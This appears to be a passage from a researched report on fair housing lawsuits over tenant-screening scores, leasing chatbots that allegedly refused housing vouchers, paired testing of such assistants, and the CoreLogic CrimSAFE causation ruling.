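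The parties also disputed whether the plaintiffs could single out one input. SafeRent argued that credit history was only part of the formula, and that the effect of the whole formula mattered because other inputs might offset a racial gap in credit history. For example, if Black applicants lost 30 points on average for credit history but gained 30 for rental payments, their average score would show no gap.

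Kelley thought this kind of offset was no reason to dismiss the case. Bankruptcies, past-due accounts and payment performance all feed into credit history, so these inputs probably move the score in the same direction, and even an eviction can result from unpaid rent. She deferred the question of which input caused any disparity. She also declined to penalize the plaintiffs for not knowing the weights, since SafeRent kept them secret.

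The defendants also said they had not caused the inequalities behind the credit gap. Kelley agreed, but held that this did not matter because they had chosen to rely on data that reflected those inequalities. Under her reasoning, a company can be responsible for using a proxy even if the company did not create the correlation that makes it a proxy.

### Whether credit checks are legitimate

SafeRent had a good argument that credit checks are normal. A HUD handbook describes them as one of the most common screening activities and allows owners to reject applicants with poor credit. Courts had repeatedly let landlords check the credit of tenants with vouchers, who still owe part of the rent. SafeRent concluded that its use of credit history could not be an "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary" barrier, the Supreme Court's phrase in *Inclusive Communities*.

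The Department of Justice answered that the handbook was for a different housing program. HUD's guidebook for the voucher program suggests that landlords consider whether an applicant has paid rent and utilities and taken care of previous homes, but it doesn't mention credit. SafeRent Solutions responded that the list was not exhaustive and that some Massachusetts housing authorities, including Brookline's, ran credit checks themselves.

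Kelley did not decide which reading was better. She read the Supreme Court's phrase as an example of the kind of policy the law is meant to reach, not as something more that plaintiffs must establish in a complaint. HUD's guidance might be relevant later.

It probably would have been. SafeRent was right that a landlord with a voucher tenant still has an interest in the tenant's share of the rent, and $620 a month is worth protecting. It also noted that tenants in hardship don't get help automatically. In one Massachusetts case, a housing authority did not have to waive the minimum rent because the tenant had never asked. These points justify checking whether an applicant can pay $620, but they don't explain why she should need the same score as someone who owes $2,000.

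### Who made the decision

SafeRent's broadest objection was that the Fair Housing Act did not apply to it because landlords, not screening companies, make housing decisions. Landlords chose the cutoff and could make exceptions, as Corcoran did for Douglas.

Kelley rejected this for two reasons. First, the Act prohibits conduct, including making a home unavailable because of race, and is not limited to landlords. Second, as the plaintiffs described the product, SafeRent "effectively controls" the result, because it alone determined how to calculate the score and Metropolitan told Louis that it could not override the answer. A court could therefore trace the disparity to SafeRent even if landlords also played a part.

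Six days earlier, a Connecticut judge had reached the opposite result for the same company in the CoreLogic case. Kelley distinguished that decision because it followed a trial and concerned a different product, CrimSAFE.

SafeRent also objected to monitoring its results for discrimination against Black and Hispanic applicants, as the plaintiffs wanted. It said it would need to know applicants' race to do this, and that courts have found landlords in violation of the Act for asking. The order does not discuss this objection, but the same practical problem affects any audit of a screening product. A company that does not record race cannot calculate an approval ratio from its own files, so it has to estimate race or get the information some other way.

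### What the ruling left open

On July 26, 2023, Kelley allowed all the housing discrimination claims to proceed against both companies. She dismissed only the claims against SafeRent under the Massachusetts consumer protection law, because the plaintiffs had not alleged conduct bad enough to count as "unfair" under that law.

The ruling did not establish that the score discriminated against anyone. No court decided whether Black or Hispanic voucher holders got lower scores, whether credit history was the reason, whether it predicted their rent payments, or whether another method would have worked as well.

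No court found that the formula left out vouchers, either. Kelley wrote in the order that the score "does not consider the financial benefits of housing vouchers", but was summarizing the plaintiffs' allegations. SafeRent briefly denied this allegation in a footnote to its second brief, without explaining how the score took vouchers into account. Later descriptions of the case often present the omission as a fact, including the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's database entry, *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*.

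### The money

SafeRent and the plaintiffs met with a mediator, a retired judge, in November 2023 and negotiated for another six weeks. Under the resulting *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), SafeRent would pay at most $2.275 million, with $1.175 million for the people the case covered and up to $1.1 million for their lawyers.

The $1.175 million also had to cover administrative costs and awards of up to $10,000 each for Louis and Douglas. According to the Clearinghouse, the court approved both awards and the full $1.1 million for the lawyers. That left $1.155 million, minus administrative costs, for everyone else. SafeRent had agreed to advance $75,000 for those costs. Accounts that give $2.275 million or $1.175 million as the amount paid to tenants therefore overstate it.

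Two groups could claim under the settlement: voucher holders whom a Massachusetts landlord had rejected because of a SafeRent score since May 25, 2021, and Black and Hispanic voucher holders rejected for the same reason since May 25, 2020. Both periods ended in April 2024 with the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Order Certifying the Classes for Settlement Purposes* (2024).

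The procedure for finding these people suggests that SafeRent's records did not reliably identify voucher holders. The company agreed to export contact details for every Massachusetts applicant it had recommended rejecting or accepting with conditions. Applicants then had to show that they had a voucher, either with documents or with a sworn statement that a housing agency could check. Those in the second group also had to swear that they were Black or Hispanic. Unreliable voucher records would fit the plaintiffs' account of the formula but would not prove it.

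### The limits on scores

SafeRent also agreed to change its products, and the changes as worded are not limited to Massachusetts. The rules depend on which version of the score a landlord uses.

SafeRent sold "affordable," "market" and "no-credit" versions. If a landlord uses the affordable version, SafeRent will send only the underlying information for every applicant, without a score or a recommendation based on one. For the other two versions, it will provide a score and recommendation only if the landlord certifies that the applicant is not using a voucher for the rental. SafeRent may have been referring to the affordable version when it denied ignoring vouchers, but the agreement's definitions do not explain how any version treated them.

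Scores that have passed an outside check are exempt. SafeRent may provide a revised version of its own score if the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, finds it "valid when used for voucher-holders". The two sides can agree on a similar organization instead. Another company's score can qualify in the same way, or that company can have it validated by an organization that both sides accept.

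The agreement does not define "valid". A score could predict missed rent among voucher holders and still reject Black voucher holders twice as often as white ones. A validator that checked only the predictions would miss the kind of disparity that led to the lawsuit. The Clearinghouse describes the requirement as validation "for fairness", which is a reasonable guess at what the plaintiffs wanted, but the agreement does not say this.

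The restrictions last five years from the date SafeRent certified that it had made the changes. They had to start within a year of the agreement, so they should end by about March 2030. The *Final Approval Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, 2024), issued on November 20, dismissed the claims against SafeRent and kept the court's power to enforce the agreement for the same five years. It also states that the settlement is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Clearinghouse recorded no further developments as of May 2025, and its entry mentions no score that has passed validation.

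Metropolitan is not a party to the agreement, although the Clearinghouse's summary says that the settlement resolved the claims against it too.

### What a landlord can still do

One weakness of the settlement is that SafeRent has to ask for the certification but does not have to investigate whether an applicant has a voucher. A landlord that certifies wrongly will still get a score.

The larger gap is that SafeRent may still pass on a credit score, such as a FICO score, as long as it names the source. If Louis applied again with her voucher, Metropolitan could receive her debts and her FICO score, without a SafeRent score or a recommendation to reject her. Someone at Metropolitan would have to decide what those debts imply about a tenant whose share of the rent is $620 a month. But Metropolitan could also set a minimum FICO score and judge her as if she paid the full $2,000. The agreement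 would not prevent this, and the new rule would rely even more directly on credit history than the SafeRent score did. Louis would have to bring a new claim to challenge that rule.

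## Leasing chatbots and undercover testing, 2023 to 2026

Many voucher holders ask whether a building takes vouchers before they apply. The reply increasingly comes from a leasing assistant, a chatbot that answers questions about apartments, schedules tours and sends application links. If the reply is that the building doesn't accept vouchers, the person, unlike Mary Louis, will probably look elsewhere instead of applying.

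When a leasing chatbot turns someone away before they apply, nobody runs a screening report, the landlord owes no adverse action notice, and the person is not counted in the landlord's approval rates. An auditor with every application and score from the building would find no trace of the refusal. The evidence is in the chat logs, or in the notes of a tester who asked the same question.

### The Harbor Group and PERQ case

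Elizabeth Richardson, a Black woman with a housing voucher, wanted to rent at Northgate Crossing Apartments in Wheeling, a suburb of Chicago. Harbor Group Management ran the complex, and PERQ supplied its leasing assistant. According to Open Communities (2024), a local fair housing nonprofit, Richardson learned from the assistant that the building would not accept her housing assistance.

She complained to Open Communities, which began investigating Harbor's other buildings in February 2023. The group looked at 99 properties, according to The Daily Northwestern's *Illinois housing management companies to settle with Open Communities* (2024), or just over 100 by the group's own count. WBEZ's *Lawsuit alleges AI was used to discriminate against renters using housing vouchers* reports that the group found more than 100 automated replies turning away people who asked about vouchers.

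Open Communities and Richardson sued Harbor, PERQ and several related companies in federal court in September 2023. They alleged that the defendants "intentionally employed" PERQ's system to communicate a blanket policy against vouchers (complaint quoted in Carey, 2023). As in the SafeRent case, the federal claim had to be about race. Open Communities' *Fair Housing Lawsuit Challenges Discriminatory AI Tools Used by Local Housing Provider* (2023) links vouchers to race by reporting that Black people made up 78 percent of voucher holders in Illinois and 85 percent in the Chicago area.

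To see how much a policy like this can matter, suppose 1,000 people ask about apartments. Of these, 400 are Black and 100 have vouchers. Among the voucher holders, 85 are Black, as in the Chicago figure. The other numbers are invented.

| | Black inquirers | Other inquirers |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about an apartment | 400 | 600 |
| Turned away because of a voucher | 85 (21%) | 15 (2.5%) |
| Could still apply | 315 (79%) | 585 (97.5%) |

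Black inquirers are 8.5 times as likely to be turned away. If the landlord then approves the remaining applicants at equal rates, the approval ratio is 1 when calculated from applications but about 0.81 (0.79 / 0.975) when calculated from inquiries.

The parties settled in January 2024, before any court ruled on the allegations. Chen, who founded a leasing technology company, writes that the chatbot "was found to" screen out voucher holders, but that was the plaintiffs' finding and not a court's. Evanston Now describes the consent decree, a settlement entered in court, which gave the two companies separate duties:

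- Harbor agreed not to deny housing to voucher applicants "based solely on their source of income". For two years it would report voucher applications and denials in eight states to Open Communities.
- PERQ agreed not to supply any client with an assistant whose replies break the Fair Housing Act by automatically denying housing to voucher applicants.
- Both would work with Open Communities to write suitable replies to questions about vouchers.

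Open Communities would also train Harbor's employees. The companies admitted nothing and kept any payment confidential.

PERQ's promise probably reached furthest, because it covered landlords who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Harbor's promise was narrower than it sounds, because the word "solely" meant Harbor could still accept a voucher and then reject the applicant for a low credit score. Alicia Pitts, a lawyer at the Legal Aid Society of Hawaii, told Civil Beat (2026) that landlords there use credit scores and income requirements to get around a similar ban. Harbor's reports to Open Communities would show rejections of that kind, but not anyone who gave up after a discouraging chat.

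### How a paired test works

Fair housing groups were posing as renters long before chatbots, and the Department of Justice has had its own testing program since 1992. The classic method is the paired test, in which two inquiries differ in one trait. For example, a group could test whether a leasing assistant gives worse service to wheelchair users by sending it two inquiries that differ only in whether the renter mentions using a wheelchair.

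1. The group writes two matched profiles, with the same income, household size and moving date.
2. It changes one trait. One tester mentions using a wheelchair and the other doesn't.
3. Both testers follow a fixed script about the same apartment, within minutes of each other, since apartments get rented.
4. They save everything that comes back, including links, offers of a tour, and how long each reply took. Silence counts as a result too.
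5. The group repeats the test many times and varies which tester goes first.

Chatbots make the last two steps much easier. A tester who phones a leasing office may have to rely on memory, whereas a chat leaves a transcript, as the law firm Spencer Fane points out in *The Next Frontier of Fair Housing Risk* (2026). The firm also notes that the testers themselves may be able to sue.

The repetition matters because many current assistants use language models, which can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose an assistant gives a discouraging reply in 10 percent of conversations, regardless of who is asking. The two testers in a pair will get different results 18 percent of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9) by chance, so one bad transcript is weak evidence of unequal treatment.

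Suppose the group runs 40 pairs. In 26, both testers get the same result. In 12, only the wheelchair user gets a discouraging reply, and in two, only the other tester does. If the assistant treated them alike, each of the 14 unequal pairs would be equally likely to favor either tester. A split of 12 to 2 or worse against the wheelchair user would then happen about 0.6 percent of the time, so this result is good evidence that mentioning the wheelchair changed the replies. Researchers use the same logic when they swap names in prompts to a language model.

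A paired test is therefore very good at showing that two people got different answers to the same question, but poor at detecting a uniform rule that burdens one group more than others. If a Black tester and a white tester had both asked Harbor's assistant about vouchers, both would presumably have received the same refusal, and the test would have found no difference. Yet in the example above, refusing vouchers turns away 21 percent of Black inquirers and 2.5 percent of the others.

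The group could use testers who differ in whether they hold a voucher, which would expose the rule at once. It would then need figures on who holds vouchers, like those Open Communities used, to show a racial effect. It would also have to think of testing for vouchers, which is the same difficulty as with Ruth's income check.

### The Greystar calls

The largest recent testing campaign over vouchers concerned Greystar, the biggest apartment manager in the United States, with more than a million apartments. On July 13, 2026, the Housing Rights Initiative, a watchdog group, filed complaints with civil rights agencies and an attorney general's office in six states and Washington, D.C., according to *Greystar Multi-State Housing Discrimination Action* by Cohen Milstein, the group's law firm. The complaints allege 114 violations of state and local laws that, unlike the federal Act, require landlords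 to accept vouchers.

The tests were recorded phone calls, made from October 2025 to July 2026. In the examples that the law firm published, a tester typically confirmed that an apartment was available, asked about using a voucher, and often asked again to rule out a misunderstanding. Cohen Milstein's *More Than 100 Civil Rights Violations Filed in Multi-State Enforcement Action* (2026) describes three kinds of unlawful answer:

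- **A flat refusal.** At a building in Arlington, Virginia, two testers called on the same day and both heard that it took no vouchers of any type.
- **A demand that the voucher cover everything.** An agent in Hawaii told a tester that her voucher had to pay the whole rent plus utilities, according to Civil Beat. Few vouchers do.
- **An income rule that ignores the voucher.** An agent in Jersey City said a tester needed income of three times the rent. For that $3,125 studio, this comes to $9,375 a month. After the tester asked how the rule applied to a voucher, the agent said that the building didn't participate in the program.

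The law firm mentions no matched callers without vouchers, so the tests it describes were not paired. Pairing was hardly necessary, because when an agent confirms that an apartment is available and then refuses a voucher for it, the same recording shows the agent's answer with and without the voucher.

The 114 violations don't give a refusal rate, though, because the law firm's announcement doesn't include the total number of calls, and the group's lawyer, Brian Corman, told Civil Beat that the complaint cited only "very clear smoking gun instances". The buildings were mostly in expensive areas with few vacancies, according to The New York Times' *Largest Landlord in the U.S. Accused of Widespread Fair Housing Violations* (2026). The watchdog's director said that landlords elsewhere are more likely to accept vouchers.

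According to Multifamily Dive, Greystar said it "remains committed to fair housing practices in everything we do" and that it trains its staff and expects them to obey the law. The Guardian's *Largest landlord in the US accused of civil rights violations* reports that Greystar did not address the specific allegations. Corman said the group warned Greystar during the testing but that the refusals continued. These remain allegations, and even if the agencies uphold them, the fines may be small. Hawaii's maximum is $2,000 for a first offense and $2,500 for each later one, so the five alleged violations there would bring at most $12,000 in fines.

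There is no sign that automated assistants were involved. The Times wrote that "employees" answered the testers, and The Guardian wrote "staff". Cohen Milstein wrote "agents", which here seems to mean ordinary leasing agents, one of whom put a tester on hold. Domus' *In the United States, AI now manages millions of properties* (2024), relaying an earlier Times report, listed some Greystar-managed apartments among those whose owners used the chatbot company EliseAI, but that doesn't link chatbots to these calls.

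The calls are still useful for designing chatbot tests because they show that asking "Do you take vouchers?" is not enough. An assistant could answer yes and then apply the wrong income rule, so a tester should also ask whether the voucher must cover the full rent and how it counts toward the minimum income.

### Vague replies and missing options

Many real replies are neither a yes nor a no. The Los Angeles Times (2026) reviewed lawsuits, each seeking at least $100,000, against dozens of landlords and agents who had answered one renter's messages about vouchers. One agent had written only, "I have to ask the owners and get back to you." The agent could have been politely refusing, or may have needed to ask the owners.

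How testers count vague replies can change the result a lot. In an earlier Illinois test, the Housing Rights Initiative reported discrimination in about 36 percent of the conversations that were clear enough to judge, according to The Real Deal (2025). If half of 100 conversations were unclear, the 50 clear ones would include 18 refusals. The true share of refusals could be anywhere from 18 percent, if none of the unclear replies were refusals, to 68 percent, if all of them were. Testers should decide how to classify vague replies before they start, and report the unclear ones separately.

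Delay can have the same effect as a refusal. Chen imagines a chatbot that instantly sends one person photos and an application link for an apartment, then tells a second person, who asked about wheelchair access, to wait until Monday for a human. By Monday the apartment is gone. The example is hypothetical, and Chen's company sells leasing technology, but the mechanism is realistic because a cautious developer might well send sensitive questions to a person. A tester who read only the reply would find nothing wrong with it, so the test has to continue until each person gets a tour or an application link.

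Software can also turn people away without a conversation. Tenant Turner, a rental platform, let landlords stop voucher holders from scheduling their own tours, according to a 2024 complaint based on testing and a review of listings. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Fair Housing Organizations and Tenant Turner Reach Agreement* (2026) reports that the company removed the function before settling and paid $85,000 to three fair housing groups. Tenant Turner admitted no wrongdoing and said that voucher holders could still contact landlords directly. Other renters, however, could book a tour without waiting for a call back.

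### Testing the assistants now in use

Leasing assistants are common, although most of the figures come from companies that sell them. In 2024 EliseAI's chief executive said that 70 percent of the 50 largest rental operators and owners used its products, according to Forney's Findings. EliseAI later surveyed 400 property management professionals and found that 91 percent of affordable housing operators had deployed some kind of AI, mostly for leasing and communication. SmarterArticles' *Rental Chatbots Get It Wrong* (2026), drawing on a local news report, describes assistants called Eva at the landlord Essex Property Trust, Zoe at the listing site Zumper and Ren at RentCafe, which launched it in August 2026.

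EliseAI also runs an assistant inside Zillow's rental listings. EliseAI says that from October 2025 to April 2026, renters who used the assistant were 43 percent more likely to apply than those who didn't. Renters who ask questions were probably more interested to begin with. Even if the assistant did cause some of the increase, an average like this can't show whether it turned some renters away. If 5 percent of users had vouchers and the assistant turned them all away, applications from other users could easily make up the difference.

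Open Communities described PERQ's assistant as "preprogrammed", so the investigators could expect the same refusal every time, and the companies could fix it by rewriting the reply. Language-model assistants are harder to test because, as Spencer Fane notes, their answers can depend on the phrasing. If a developer wrote a rule for "Section 8", the common name for the voucher program, the assistant might answer "Do you accept Section 8?" correctly but fail when a renter writes that the housing authority pays part of her rent. Testers need to ask each question in several ways and should repeat the tests after every update.

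Chen says fair housing groups can run dozens of such inquiries in an afternoon, and Spencer Fane says they are already examining these systems, but neither describes a particular test or its results. Federal funding cuts have forced some of these groups to close temporarily and most to reduce services, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026). Landlords could also do the testing, and they have a reason to. SmarterArticles reports that California's real estate regulator has warned license holders that they remain responsible for information AI produces.

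Testers also need to know the right answer for each building, which depends on state and local law. Virginia forbids landlords with more than four rental units from refusing vouchers, according to The Richmonder's *Major Richmond apartment operator hit with multistate fair housing complaint*. In New York City, landlords are challenging the local rules after a court held that a requirement to accept Section 8 was unconstitutional, according to City Limits' *Landlords Aim To Further Dent Protections for Housing Voucher Holders* (2026). An assistant that gives the same reply about vouchers in every state will therefore be wrong in at least one, even if it treats everyone who asks identically.

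## The CoreLogic case, 2018 to 2026: who causes a denial

Harbor Group and PERQ settled before any court decided whether a software supplier is responsible when a landlord turns people away. The Second Circuit decided a version of that question in February 2026. A landlord had rejected Mikhail Arroyo, a disabled man, after CoreLogic's CrimSAFE flagged a shoplifting charge, and the court held that CoreLogic did not cause the rejection. The discrimination claim over criminal records therefore failed without any court deciding whether CrimSAFE excluded Black and Latino applicants more often than white ones, although the plaintiffs had presented evidence on this at trial.

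### A charge the leasing agent could not see

In April 2016 Arroyo, a Latino man in his early twenties, was ready to leave a nursing home. An accident the year before had left him unable to walk, talk or care for himself. His mother, Carmen Arroyo, asked to move to a two-bedroom apartment in her building in Windham, Connecticut, so he could live with her. WinnResidential, which managed the building and more than 120,000 apartments nationwide, entered his details into CrimSAFE. The report contained the words "Record(s) Found" and an instruction to "verify the applicability of these records to your applicant".

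The leasing agent couldn't do that because WinnResidential let only senior managers see the underlying records. Its executives feared that leasing commissions would influence on-site staff. The agent told Carmen Arroyo that the company had denied the application and gave her CoreLogic's phone number on a sticky note. Judge Vanessa Bryant describes these events in her post-trial decision, *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr, et al. v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* (D. Conn. 2023).

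The record was a single charge of retail theft, filed in Pennsylvania in July 2014, when Arroyo was 20. It was a "summary offense", less serious than a misdemeanor, for goods worth under $150. These details come from *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* (2020), Bryant's earlier District of Connecticut ruling on which claims could go to trial. WinnResidential's settings counted any theft charge from the previous three years.

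The charge was still pending when WinnResidential rejected him. Pennsylvania withdrew it a year later, in April 2017, after Carmen Arroyo sent the court her son's medical history. One passage in the 2020 ruling reads as if the charge had been dismissed before the rejection.

She had spent months trying to get the record from CoreLogic. The company asked for a power of attorney, which her son was too disabled to grant. It later agreed to accept the certificate that made her his conservator, or legal guardian, but only with a visible court seal, which her copies lacked. In December 2016, she finally learned from WinnResidential about the charge.

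The Connecticut Fair Housing Center, a nonprofit, helped her file a complaint with the state's human rights commission. WinnResidential answered that it did not know the facts behind its applicants' criminal records and trusted the results it received. It accepted Mikhail Arroyo in June 2017, ten days after a hearing. By then he had spent another 14 months in the nursing home. WinnResidential later agreed to pay $50,000. The center and the Arroyos sued CoreLogic in April 2018.

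### The evidence on race and criminal records

CoreLogic's data did not allow a comparison of how often CrimSAFE flagged applicants of each race, which is the obvious test for a disparity. The company knew the race of about 80 percent of the applicants it matched to a criminal record, but of none of the others. If 30 percent of the flagged applicants were Black, the disparity would be large if 10 percent of all applicants were Black, but there would be no disparity if 30 percent were.

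Bryant allowed the plaintiffs to use figures for the general population instead, partly because companies could otherwise avoid disparate impact claims by not recording race. The plaintiffs' figures showed that Black people in the United States were more than four times as likely as white people to have ever been in jail or prison, and Latinos two and a half times as likely. The gaps in incarceration were wider in Connecticut.

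Those figures mixed people awaiting trial with people who had been convicted. To separate them, Bryant added federal data on adults in custody at the end of 2015.

| Per 100,000 adults | In jail | In prison for more than a year |
|---|---|---|
| White | 169 | 312 |
| Latino | 174 | 820 |
| Black | 607 | 1,745 |

The jail column is closer to Arroyo's situation than the prison column, because many people in jail are awaiting trial, while everyone in the prison column is serving a sentence. In the jail column, there is almost no gap between Latino and white adults (174 / 169 = 1.03), but the ratio of Black to white adults is 3.6. Jail is still a poor measure of who gets charged, since many people with minor charges never spend a night there.

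Arrest records would have been better, but Connecticut did not record arrests by ethnicity. In 2016 Black people made up about 30 percent of those arrested in the state and 11 percent of its population, but there was no such figure for Latinos. The plaintiffs pointed out that Latinos accounted for 42 percent of federal drug arrests in 2014. CoreLogic called this irrelevant. Bryant disagreed, but federal drug arrests are weak evidence of who gets charged with shoplifting.

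Christopher Wildeman, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, tried to reason backward from incarceration to arrests and charges. If Latinos and white people were charged equally often, but Latinos were 2.5 times as likely to be incarcerated, then a charge would have to be 2.5 times as likely to lead to incarceration for a Latino defendant. Wildeman thought differences this large after arrest were very unlikely, so some of the disparity must already exist among people who are arrested or charged. This is a good argument that there is a disparity in arrests or charges, but it doesn't establish its size.

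CoreLogic objected that its customers' applicants were not typical of the state. Hartford's population, for example, was 38 percent Black, and Willimantic's was 7 percent. Bryant replied that the relevant comparison was between the rates at which Black and white applicants are flagged. If landlords in both cities flag 12 percent of Black applicants and 5 percent of white ones, the disparity is the same in both, however many Black people live there. The plaintiffs had also shown that the racial gaps in incarceration persisted at every income level, which partly answered the objection that people seeking subsidized housing differ from the state's population.

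The company also argued that any effect was too small to matter, because CrimSAFE had found a record for fewer than 7 percent of Connecticut applicants. The invented rates of 12 and 5 percent are consistent with this if one applicant in five is Black. If landlords reject everyone CrimSAFE flags, they reject Black applicants 2.4 times as often, even though the approval ratio of 0.88 / 0.95, or about 0.93, makes the difference look minor. Bryant noted that another court had found a disparate impact when a rule affected less than 1 percent of people.

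Bryant concluded in 2020 that a reasonable judge or jury could side with either party on the statistics. Wildeman and a second expert, Allan Parnell, then testified at the trial, which took ten days between March and November 2022. In *Page Proof Principal Brief of Plaintiffs-Appellants, Cross-Appellees*, Dunn, Webber and Kirschner (2023) wrote for the plaintiffs that this evidence showed disparities in every rental market in Connecticut. Bryant did not evaluate the evidence in her 2023 decision, because she ruled for CoreLogic on other grounds.

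### Whether a pending charge justifies a rejection

Bryant ruled in 2020 that no reasonable factfinder could accept a pending arrest, without any details, as sufficient reason to screen someone out. This resolved one question at step two of the disparate impact test, where the defendant must justify its practice.

CoreLogic's main evidence was a federal study that found police had rearrested 83 percent of released prisoners within nine years. But the study covered people who had served prison sentences, and Arroyo had only been charged. CoreLogic's expert, Jay Kacirk, first testified that arrests without convictions were irrelevant to a rental decision. He later said a pending charge could matter if the applicant was "on the verge of incarceration". That is a fair reason to treat pending charges differently from dismissed ones, since a tenant who goes to prison may stop paying rent. But it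 hardly applies to a first shoplifting charge for goods worth less than $150.

Bryant left open whether old convictions could justify a rejection. CrimSAFE let landlords look back 99 years, but Lila Kazemian, an expert for the plaintiffs, testified that people who go five to nine years without an arrest become about as unlikely to offend as people with no record.

The plaintiffs also proposed four less discriminatory alternatives, and Bryant's responses in 2020 show how specific such a proposal has to be.

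- **Ignore arrests that did not lead to a conviction.** CoreLogic could clearly do this, but the parties disputed whether it would reduce the disparity.
- **Limit how far back convictions count.** The plaintiffs had not said what the limit should be for each type of crime. At trial they argued for nine years.
- **Have CoreLogic weigh each applicant's circumstances.** The company received little more than a name, a birth date and an address, so it did not have the necessary information.
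- **Send the landlord the full record instead of a decision.** Bryant left this for trial, because the parties disagreed about who could already see the records.

CoreLogic won because the plaintiffs could not connect the company to the rejection. If the case had gone past step one, CoreLogic would have struggled to defend the use of Arroyo's charge.

### How the trial changed the judge's view

In 2020 Bryant had thought that connection plausible. She wrote that CoreLogic and WinnResidential "acted hand-in-glove to deny Mr. Arroyo housing". CoreLogic had marketed CrimSAFE as a product that made decisions, and it had written the list of offenses that landlords chose from. One category combined vandalism with traffic accidents that caused damage, so a landlord could not exclude applicants for one without also excluding them for the other. A CoreLogic training document also suggested that a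 landlord could hide the details of a record from all of its own staff, including administrators.

CoreLogic won the dispute about access at trial. By default, every new CrimSAFE user could see the full records. WinnResidential had turned this off for its on-site staff, but its executives could still see everything. No customer had hidden the records from all its employees. CoreLogic trained leasing staff to check that a record belonged to the applicant and then to consult their own company's policy. A regional manager at WinnResidential testified that he thought CrimSAFE decided who qualified. Bryant did not find him credible, because he remembered little about the case and a more senior executive contradicted him.

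Some evidence still pointed the other way. In an August 2015 sales proposal, CoreLogic promised to deliver an "accept/decline leasing decision" to the landlord's staff. Bryant discounted such language as outdated, but Dunn and colleagues noted that the proposal was less than nine months old when WinnResidential screened Arroyo. CoreLogic's account managers told landlords what settings other customers used, though they added that the choice was the landlord's. Notes from a 2019 meeting with WinnResidential list its settings under the advice "If having issues with criminal element at the properties, possibly increase".

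CoreLogic had a strong argument from comparing CrimSAFE with its cheaper product, CrimCHECK, which reports every criminal record it finds. Among the same applicants, CrimCHECK found a record for 14 percent and CrimSAFE for 6 percent. St. George and O'Toole (2024), in *Page Proof Brief for Defendant-Appellee/Cross-Appellant CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC*, concluded that CrimSAFE "enables housing acceptances, not denials". This is true if the landlord would otherwise reject everyone with a record. A landlord who would otherwise read each record, or not check at all, might accept more people without CrimSAFE.

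Bryant decided in 2023 that the Fair Housing Act did not apply to CoreLogic because its connection to the rejection was "tenuous".

### What the Second Circuit decided

The Second Circuit agreed with the result but corrected the reasoning. Bryant had asked first whether the Act covered CoreLogic. The court held that the Act exempts no class of defendant, because the words "otherwise make unavailable" refer to results, not to who causes them. Courts have applied or considered applying the Act to banks, insurers, local governments and real estate agents. A screening company can therefore be liable too, if the plaintiff proves that it proximately caused the harm, meaning that its conduct led to the harm directly enough for the law to impose liability.

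The judges found no such link, because WinnResidential controlled five matters:

1. how to configure CrimSAFE, including which records counted and how far back to look
2. which employees could see the full criminal record
3. what message accompanied the result and appeared in the rejection letter
4. whether a result led to action or further investigation, and whether to send a letter
5. whether to approve or deny the application

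CoreLogic sorted the records into categories and offered the filters. In the judges' view, the housing provider controlled everything else.

The Second Circuit applied the "first-step" rule, which limits liability to harms that occur at the first step after the defendant's conduct. The rule comes partly from *Bank of America v. City of Miami* (2017), in which Miami claimed that discriminatory mortgages had led to foreclosures, which lowered property values and then the city's tax revenue. The Supreme Court held that a bank was not liable for such losses just because they were foreseeable. In Arroyo's case, the Second Circuit counted from the moment CoreLogic supplied the software. WinnResidential then chose the software's settings, restricted access to the records and decided on the application, so the denial came several steps later.

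The number of causal steps depends on where the count starts. If the relevant conduct was the "Record(s) Found" report, as the plaintiffs maintained, nothing came between it and the leasing agent's refusal. Arroyo was also the person WinnResidential turned away, whereas Miami was complaining about distant economic effects. Bryant had noted in 2020 that another federal judge gave up counting steps because the method was too easy to manipulate.

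Even so, the Second Circuit had a good reason to start where it did. WinnResidential learned from the report only what it had asked, which was whether an applicant had a theft charge from the past three years. The court's reasoning would apply less well if a landlord wanted to exclude vandals and CrimSAFE flagged someone for a traffic accident, because the fault would then lie in a category that CoreLogic wrote and the landlord could not change.

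The court also rejected a claim that CoreLogic's demand for a power of attorney discriminated against disabled people. CoreLogic had never received another request from a conservator, so one family's experience did not establish a policy or a disparate impact. Bryant had awarded Arroyo $1,000 plus punitive damages under the Fair Credit Reporting Act for the same demand. The Second Circuit also reversed that award, because his mother never sent a valid certificate even after CoreLogic told her what it needed.

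### The case for holding CoreLogic responsible

Dunn and colleagues argued that the Act covers anything that directly and foreseeably makes housing harder to obtain. WinnResidential paid extra for CrimSAFE so its staff would not have to interpret criminal records. An applicant without a match passed automatically, while Arroyo had to persuade someone to make an exception. On this view, the report harmed him even if WinnResidential might later have changed its mind. The Second Circuit answered that many people make housing harder to obtain and the Act does not make all of them liable.

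The plaintiffs' best precedent was *Jeanty v. McKey & Poague* (7th Cir. 1974), in which a property management firm refused to rent to Black applicants because the building's owner did not want them. The firm was liable for its own conduct even though the owner had set the policy. Dunn and colleagues argued that CrimSAFE did the same job automatically. They did not claim that CoreLogic, as WinnResidential's agent, was liable for WinnResidential's conduct. Agency law makes the company that gives the instructions liable for its agent's conduct, not the reverse.

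The Second Circuit did not discuss *Jeanty*. One difference is that the management firm in *Jeanty* turned people away itself, while a WinnResidential employee rejected Arroyo. CrimSAFE could also email rejection letters to applicants unless the landlord canceled them within a set time, but WinnResidential didn't use that feature at Arroyo's building. A case in which a landlord used it and never canceled a letter would be much closer to *Jeanty*.

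Another argument relied on a HUD regulation that makes a person liable for failing to correct a third party's discrimination if the person should have known about it and had the power to stop it. On April 4, 2016, HUD warned that landlords could not justify rejecting people for arrests without convictions. CoreLogic emailed its customers about the warning on April 15, so it knew of the problem 11 days before WinnResidential screened Arroyo. It could have stopped reporting such records through CrimSAFE, and it already left out those more than seven years old, as the Fair Credit Reporting Act required.

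CoreLogic responded that it had told customers to review their settings with their lawyers. WinnResidential changed its settings in May and July 2016, which suggests that the landlord was in control. The Second Circuit reasoned that federal law allows companies to report charges less than seven years old, and that CoreLogic had no duty to withhold lawful information just because a landlord might misuse it. The court did not discuss the HUD regulation.

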